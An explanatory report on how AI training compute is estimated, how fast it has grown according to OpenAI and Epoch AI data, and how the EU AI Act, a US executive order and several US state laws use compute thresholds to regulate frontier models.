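# Training compute: how the operations used to train AI models are counted, tracked and written into law

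## What training compute is and how it is estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it as the standard measure of a model's scale because it combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number. Since 2023, governments have also used it to decide which models subject their developers to extra duties. Many developers do not publish their models' training compute, so many of the available figures are outside estimates, often from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development.

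Most of the models this report covers are language models, the kind behind chatbots. A language model is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters (N in the formulas below). It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, reports an average of about four characters per English token. Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a huge number of tokens (D) through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Post-training then adapts the model to answer questions and follow instructions. It can include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the parameters according to how the attempts score.

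### The units

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores with a fractional part. The plural is also FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, so it relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. These abbreviations are used inconsistently. Meta's paper uses "FLOPs" for a total, while the chip maker NVIDIA uses "FLOPS" for a speed.

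Training compute totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. The number 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and raising the exponent by one means ten times more. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an Epoch AI guide with worked examples, puts the original transformer at about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most language models still follow the design of that 2017 model. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its datasets is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 70 million times as much.

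Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day instead. This is the number of operations a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in a day (86,400 seconds), which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Despite the "/s" in its name, the unit measures total operations, not speed.

### Counting the operations

The rule that most estimates start from goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

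C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute. The 6 comes from counting the operations needed to train on one token. As the token passes forward through the model, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N for the forward pass.

The training program then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes two calculations in every layer. One finds how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, and the program uses that result in its calculations for the preceding layer. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations. The forward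 and backward passes together take 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. If the developer runs the same text through the model three times, its tokens count three times in D.

Updating the parameters also takes arithmetic, but developers do it only once per batch of tokens. Meta's batches for its largest Llama model grew to 16 million tokens, so the update added a negligible amount of arithmetic per token.

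A model uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers. Looking up a row requires no multiplication, so Kaplan and colleagues leave the table's entries, called "embedding" parameters, out of N. Including them makes a visible difference in a small model. Applying the rule to all 213 million parameters of the original transformer gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than a third above Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the effect is negligible.

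The more serious omission is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others in the same passage. The number of operations it needs per token rises with the length of the passage, regardless of N. Kaplan and colleagues, who worked with passages of 1,024 tokens, showed that attention's share of the operations stays small as long as the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent one token) is much greater than a twelfth of the passage length. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, easily meets this condition, with a width of 16,384 and most of its pretraining done on passages of 8,192 tokens. Even so, NVIDIA's full count for this model, which includes attention, is about 9% above 6N per token.

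At 131,072 tokens, the longest passages Meta used, NVIDIA's formula gives about 2.3 times 6N. Meta put off long passages until late in pretraining for this reason, and used only about 800 billion tokens in that stage, against 15.6 trillion overall. Even if all 800 billion had come in full-length passages, the attention that 6ND leaves out would be only about 7% of the total. For a model trained mostly on long documents, 6ND would underestimate compute by much more.

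Even so, 6ND remains in use. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it "the standard approximation" and uses it to compare more than a dozen models.

### Counting the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design, only of the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. Utilisation is always well below 100% because chips are idle while data arrives from memory, which has not sped up as fast as arithmetic. In a large cluster, they are also idle while data arrives from other chips over the network. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models when the developer gives no figure, and its more recent documentation puts the typical range at 30 to 50%.

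Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. The operation count takes 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same total, which is about 440,000 petaflop/s-days in the older unit. For the hardware method, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page, the model card for the whole family, lists 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip for the 405B model. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit number format behind Meta's utilisation figures. At that rate, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in those hours. The two methods agree if utilisation was about 35%.

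Meta's paper, however, reports 38 to 43%. Using 41%, the figure for most of the chips at full scale, gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a fifth too high. Lost time probably explains part of the gap. Meta's percentages describe chips that are busy training, and with up to 16,384 of them in one job, a single failure could force a restart. Over one 54-day period Meta counted 466 interruptions, most of them from faulty hardware, and it puts the time spent on useful training at somewhat over 90%. The computation for attention probably explains the rest. Adding NVIDIA's 9% for attention to the operation count raises the required utilisation to 38%, while 41% of peak for 90% of the time is 37%. The published inputs therefore agree to within a few per cent, which is about as close as this kind of estimate can get.

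### One wrong input

Counting the wrong parameters can cause a much larger error for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Much of such a model consists of separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. N has to be the number of active parameters, because the others are not used in processing the token. The rule then gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total of 671 billion instead gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is eighteen times too high.

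A mistake of that size has legal consequences. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The mistake raises the pretraining count for DeepSeek-V3 from a third of that threshold to six times the threshold.

Checking the figure with the hardware method would have revealed the error. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. If the H800's peak speed matches the H100's, the chips could have performed at most 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, even in the fastest number format DeepSeek used. To reach 6 × 10²⁵, they would have had to run at three times their peak speed.

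### Which operations count

So far the count has covered one successful pretraining run, with every operation worth the same. Both of those conventions are open to dispute.

Estimating training compute from chip-hours requires knowing which number format was used. A computer can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and it calculates faster but less precisely with fewer bits. The H100's peak doubles from 989 to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s when it goes from 16 bits to 8. NVIDIA trained the 405B Llama design for a few steps in each format on 576 chips, and a step took 17.5 seconds with 16 bits and 11 seconds with 8. The operation count was the same, but utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, fell from 55% to 44% because the actual speed less than doubled. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, and its chip-hours imply a utilisation of about 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit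 peak. An outsider who assumed the customary 30 to 50% of the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the total by a factor of roughly two or three.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, says that an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a more precise 32-bit one, with no adjustment. One advantage is that this keeps the hardware method comparable with 6ND, which does not depend on number format. The drawback is that two models with equal totals may have been trained at different precisions.

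Epoch AI's guide defines training compute as the operations that go into the final version of a system, which excludes failed runs and experiments. Some experiments are small compared with the final run. The trial runs Meta used to choose the size of its 405B model took at most 10²² FLOP each, less than a three-thousandth of the final run. But a developer may run many experiments, and few report the total. DeepSeek's report notes that its cost of $5.576 million covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on design and data. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to what it takes to develop a model from scratch. Crashes cause a smaller discrepancy, because chip-hours can include work that was lost and repeated, while 6ND never does.

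Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model or an earlier version of the same one, raises a similar problem. Generating it takes about 2N operations per token, because only the forward pass is needed. For one part of its post-training data, Meta typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best. It reports over 25 million synthetic examples in its model card. If the 405B model wrote all of them, and each took 30 attempts of 850 tokens (about the average length of an example in Meta's fine-tuning data), generating them would have taken around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over 1% of pretraining compute. The share would be much larger for a developer that generated a large part of its pretraining data this way.

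In reinforcement learning, the operations that 6ND leaves out can outnumber those it includes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on reducing the compute this stage uses, counts 2N operations for every token that the model generates in its attempts and 6N for every token that the training program then uses to adjust the parameters. If the program uses every attempt, the total is 8N per token and 6ND misses a quarter of it. If the model instead makes 16 attempts of equal length at a hard problem and the program uses only the one that succeeded, generation takes 32N operations for each token of that attempt and the update takes 6N, so 6ND counts less than a sixth of the total.

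How much this adds to a model's total depends on how long the stage lasts. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million chip-hours, under 0.2%, so leaving it out would barely change the total. But if a developer uses reinforcement learning at length to train a model to reason through hard problems, leaving it out would make the estimate significantly too low.

There is no universally accepted definition of which stages count as training compute, so two totals for the same model can differ and each be correct under its own definition. Epoch AI's main figure includes pretraining and any earlier model that the developer built on, and puts fine-tuning (further training of a finished base model) in a separate column. The recitals of the EU's AI Act are broader, counting pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set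 a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards it.

### When the developer says little

For many leading models, each method lacks some of its inputs. Epoch AI's database covers over 3,700 models, according to its *AI scaling* page, and the documentation describes how staff fill the gaps. They prefer counting operations, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. When they have to use the hardware method, they may infer the chip from the company and the year. Google, for instance, would probably have used its own latest chips at the time. They also guess the number format, usually assuming 32 bits for work from before 2019 and a faster 16-bit format for later models from big companies. The format is harder to guess for academic work, and the few doctoral students Epoch AI asked typically said they did not tune such settings.

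If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It takes models whose training compute is public, fits a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark, and uses the curves to estimate how much compute a model with the observed scores would normally have needed. For leading models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Llama 3, because including less efficient models would have made the estimates too high. The method assumes that compute predicts scores, so Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study whether it does.

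Epoch AI gives each entry one of three labels, each standing for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, and covers cases where only the utilisation is missing. "Likely" means within a factor of 10. MedBERT, a medical language model, has this label because its developers did not state the number format, which alone could change the estimate fourfold. "Speculative" means within a factor of 31. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, has this label because its estimate is based on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run.

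A speculative estimate can be off by a factor of 31 either way, so an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with anything from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes both the European and American thresholds. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models is growing about fivefold a year, so a factor of 31 is equivalent to about two years of growth.

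## How fast training compute has grown

*AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimated how fast training compute was growing by plotting it against time for 15 AI systems. All were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. The earliest was AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognising objects in photographs. Others translated text, transcribed speech or played video games. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that played the board game Go, used the most compute. Compute doubled every 3.4 months along the line of best fit, and rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

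A 300,000-fold rise in training compute takes about 18 doublings, which at 3.4 months each is 62 months. That closely matches the 61 months between the appearance of AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. According to OpenAI, doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced only a sevenfold rise.

### Where the 2018 trend would have led

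OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. It puts AlexNet at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which makes AlphaGo Zero about 1.5 × 10²³. Extending the trend another 110 months, to December 2026, adds about 32 doublings and gives about 8 × 10³² FLOP. That is more than a million times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4, which was still the largest run in Epoch AI's summary in September 2026. Part of the gap is due to Grok 4's age, but even in July 2025, when xAI released it, the trend would have predicted about 50,000 times more compute than Grok 4 used.

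No one could carry out a training run of 8 × 10³² FLOP today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Running at peak speed, those chips would need about 1,300 years to finish the run.

The trend broke down within three years. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison by Alex Lyzhov, who found that the largest model of 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest model would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

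With only 15 data points, the last few strongly affect the slope, and one of them, AlphaGo Zero, was unusual. It learned by reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that most of its compute went into simulating games to generate training data. It was also very expensive for its time. Sevilla and colleagues quote rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

The pace could not last because costs were rising too fast. According to OpenAI, growth had come mainly from researchers using more chips in parallel and paying for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight chips, so researchers could add many more. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought absolute limits were far off because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. The hardware for the largest runs then cost single-digit millions of dollars. If compute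 grows tenfold a year, runs stay the same length and a dollar buys 35% more computing power each year (a rate Epoch AI uses in a later analysis), the cost of a cluster rises from $5 million to $1 trillion in about six years.

### A longer record

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as in OpenAI's sample. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Around 2010, as researchers took up deep learning (neural networks with many layers), the doubling time fell to about six months. In late 2015, starting with DeepMind's original AlphaGo, companies began training much larger models that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as the earlier trend implied. Among these larger models, compute doubled only about every ten months.

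The large models help explain OpenAI's result. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, training compute doubled every 3.7 months across the 31 systems between AlexNet and the end of 2017, almost the same rate as OpenAI found. But the large models all come late in that period, so including them makes a single trend line steeper. Without them, the doubling time is 4.5 months.

However, the evidence for a separate group is fairly thin. The group has only 16 models in the main analysis, and Sevilla and colleagues first picked them out by eye, then chose a numerical cut-off to match. They say they are not confident in the distinction and also consider a simpler explanation, that a single trend slowed after 2017. The slower growth among the largest models could be due to chip shortages, engineering difficulties or limited budgets. It could also mean that companies had trained large models without publishing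 them.

### Epoch AI's datasets

Epoch AI's database grew out of this collection. Its coverage of early systems is sparse, with only 215 models from before 2010. Epoch AI calls a model "notable" if it meets any of several criteria:

- over 5,000 citations (the bar used to be 1,000)
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the most expensive model's cost if that is higher
- over a million monthly users
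- state-of-the-art performance
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

A "frontier" model is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, though some of Epoch AI's analyses use the top five.

Many notable models have no compute estimate. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) found about 450 entries with an estimate from 2010 to 2024. For 2023, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports estimates for 44 of 70 notable base models, not counting later versions that developers made by further training.

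Epoch AI takes the logarithm of each model's training compute and fits a straight line to these values by publication date. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and the slope gives the growth rate. It then draws 1,000 random samples from the same list of models, allowing repeats, and refits the line to each sample. The spread of slopes gives a range for the growth rate.

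Estimates of growth still depend on which models are included. In 2024, Epoch AI found that frontier compute had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010, but that a trend that slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018 fitted the data better. The 4.2-fold figure leaves out AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master. Including them lowers the rate after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year.

Training compute for language models grew faster, at 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, because they started well below the frontier. After the largest ones caught up around 2020, their growth slowed to about fivefold a year.

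### The current estimate

On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI still estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% range is four- to sixfold. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by nearly 8,000.

| Source and models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
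|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 well-known systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, excluding the large group | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, the large group | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

GPT-3, the record holder in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Grok 4, the record holder five years later, took about 1,700 times as much. Training compute therefore grew 4.3-fold a year between the two, towards the lower end of Epoch AI's range.

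Epoch AI also tested its 2024 estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year by projecting forwards from GPT-3. The projection gives between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a weak test, because GPT-4 was already in the data used to estimate the growth rate. Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch AI gets rates from 3.2- to 6.9-fold a year, which would have implied between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 still falls inside that range, but a forecaster in 2020 could have predicted its compute only roughly.

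### What drives the growth, and what may slow it

Epoch AI attributes the growth in frontier models' training compute since 2018 to more chips per run (1.69-fold a year), longer runs (1.53-fold) and faster chips (1.41-fold). Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated from their logarithms, and are about 40%, 33% and 27%. Together they give 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measures directly, because some models lack data on one or more factors. Higher utilisation may have added another 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. More chips and longer runs also make training more expensive, and the dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year.

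Runs cannot usefully keep getting longer. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and methods, or wait and train for less time with better ones. Epoch AI assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. It also assumes a threefold annual gain from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods or data that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Together, these make a month of training about four times as productive if the developer starts a year later. If a run uses the chips and methods available at its start, the useful work from a run of L years that ends on a fixed date is proportional to

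L ÷ 4.05ᴸ

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months for the longest worthwhile run (90% range: 6.1 to 14.2 months). Training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Without the contribution from longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

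The supply of chips may not sustain this growth for long. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of frontier training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the world's. A company can outgrow the world's supply only while it has a small share of the chips. Once the leading developers use most of the supply, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

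### How many models are above a given size

The two training compute thresholds that matter most in law are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries, and its staff could not rule out another 22. Only nine of the 33 have high-precision estimates, and none of those nine comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight have no numerical estimate, but Epoch AI includes them because of their performance and the hardware available to their developers.

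For some of the others, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ line if its true figure is close to it.

Only two entries are above 10²⁶. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, but the Claude figure is speculative and its likely range starts at 5 × 10²⁵.

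In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2030 projections range from 61 models in a conservative scenario, where spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, to 528 in an aggressive one, where that spending reaches $1 trillion.

Kumar and Manning project how much compute the whole AI industry will use and assume that 30 to 40% of it goes into training released models. They then divide that amount among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165), and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (median 81). Steady growth between Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and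 2030 would give roughly 120 models above 10²⁶ by then, above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's data, so they are not independent.

Much of the increase comes from measuring growing models against a fixed size. When Kumar and Manning instead count models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, the median stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

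### What the records miss

Rough estimates can still give a good long-run growth rate. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of models, and if every estimate were double the true value, the growth rate would be the same. The rate is much less certain over short periods. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% range from 1.5- to 11.8-fold.

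Errors that increase over time are harder to deal with because they change the estimated growth rate. Compute estimates based on benchmark scores have this problem, since they increasingly overstate the compute of newer, more efficient models. For this reason, Epoch AI chose not to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its scores.

Missing models are probably the most serious problem in tracking current growth. In May 2026 Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data after early 2025 on closed frontier models, which outsiders cannot download. The fivefold rate therefore mostly describes growth up to early 2025, and a slowdown since then could easily have gone unnoticed. Continuing the trend from Grok 4 would put the largest run of December 2026 at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the public record contains nothing near that size. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in a Chinese news report,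 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which leaves open how much the largest ones took.

Spending is easier to track than training compute but is a poor substitute for it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year. Companies also use compute to run experiments and serve customers, so their spending can rise quickly even if their largest training runs do not grow. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know how much compute each of their models took and could publish the figures immediately.

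## How laws use training compute as a trigger

A law that puts extra duties on the most capable AI models needs a test to identify them, ideally one that works before release. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best test available. A developer can estimate it with little effort from the planned size of the model and its training data, so a regulator can learn about a model before training has finished. Companies that rent out chips can check the figure from their own records without learning how the model works. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold mostly exempts small developers.

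The outside check only works for people with access to those records, because public estimates are too rough to enforce a law with.

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They therefore want to use thresholds as a first filter. Under their proposal, a model that crosses a threshold would come to the regulator's attention, its developer would have to test it, and the precautions needed would depend on the results. Capability tests track risk better than compute does, but developers cannot run them before a model exists, and they cannot count a model's users before its release.

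They also expect regulators to have to change the thresholds, though it is not obvious whether to raise or lower them. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a threshold, because smaller training runs then produce equally capable models. Two reasons to raise it are that cheaper computing lets smaller companies exceed a fixed threshold, and that models above it may turn out to be fairly harmless.

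| Law | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None for models; separate rule for large clusters | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider can contest; Commission can designate smaller models | Notify, evaluate, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |
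| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits, incident reports | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Transparency and incident reports; published safety framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 |
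| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on SB 53 | Audits for large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports, annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |

### The US executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report. Until it did, the order's own thresholds applied. The main one covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations counted too, a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to a number format without fractions.

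For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Specialised biological models are usually far smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would not have covered them.

The cluster rule applied to machines in a single data centre that were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and together had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Owners had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak but only half as many at their 8-bit peak, and the order did not specify a number format. At 35% utilisation, such a cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, so the reports would have shown the government who had the equipment to cross the model threshold.

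Developers of models above the threshold had to report their training activities, how they protected the models' weights (parameters) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They did not need permission to train the models or release them. Heim and Koessler thought this broadly fitted the idea of a first filter.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, the earliest model above 10²⁶ FLOP on Epoch AI's list, came out the following month, so the threshold had little chance to be tested in practice. By October 2026 the federal approach had become a self-regulatory framework, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

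### The European presumption

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider (the company that places the model on the market) that disagrees has to argue that the model lacks these capabilities.

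Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission tells providers to estimate the total training compute before a large pretraining run begins, so the notification can come before the model exists.

The provider can use the notification to argue that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power from 2 August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15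 million, whichever is higher.

A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP is not necessarily exempt, because the Commission can designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In principle, the Commission could designate DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining used a third of that compute. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

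The Commission can also change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change within three months and can extend that period by another three.

### What Europe counts

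Heim and Koessler favored counting only pretraining compute, whereas the Act's recitals also include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerned pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model), and that developers would have to recalculate the total after every round of fine-tuning. The argument that fine-tuning adds little compute does not hold for a model trained with a large amount of reinforcement learning.

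Under the July 2025 guidelines, providers can either count operations or estimate compute from hardware use, and the result should be accurate to within 30%. A developer with complete records should be able to achieve that. But an error within that margin can still put a model on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For example, a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

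The guidelines also use training compute in a rough test of whether the general-purpose rules apply to a model. A model meets the test if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as documentation, unless the models also pose systemic risk.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

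This rule spares the many businesses that adapt a model for their own use. A modification on the scale of DeepSeek-V3's post-training would fall far below the one-third threshold. But a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably, for instance by removing its safeguards, without making the company that did it a provider.

### The American state laws

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI legislation, shows that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, and the dollar amounts would have risen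 with inflation.

A cost condition gradually weakens a compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour for DeepSeek-V3. At that price, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million, based on the chip-hours that either DeepSeek or Meta reports for pretraining. If a dollar buys 35% more computing each year, the same run would cost less than $100 million within two years, and the law would no longer cover it.

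Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but imposes much lighter duties. The new law built on the work of experts he had convened, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while requiring them to disclose evidence that the state can check.

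SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations the developer uses for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Unlike the EU's recitals, SB 53 does not list synthetic data generation as part of the total.

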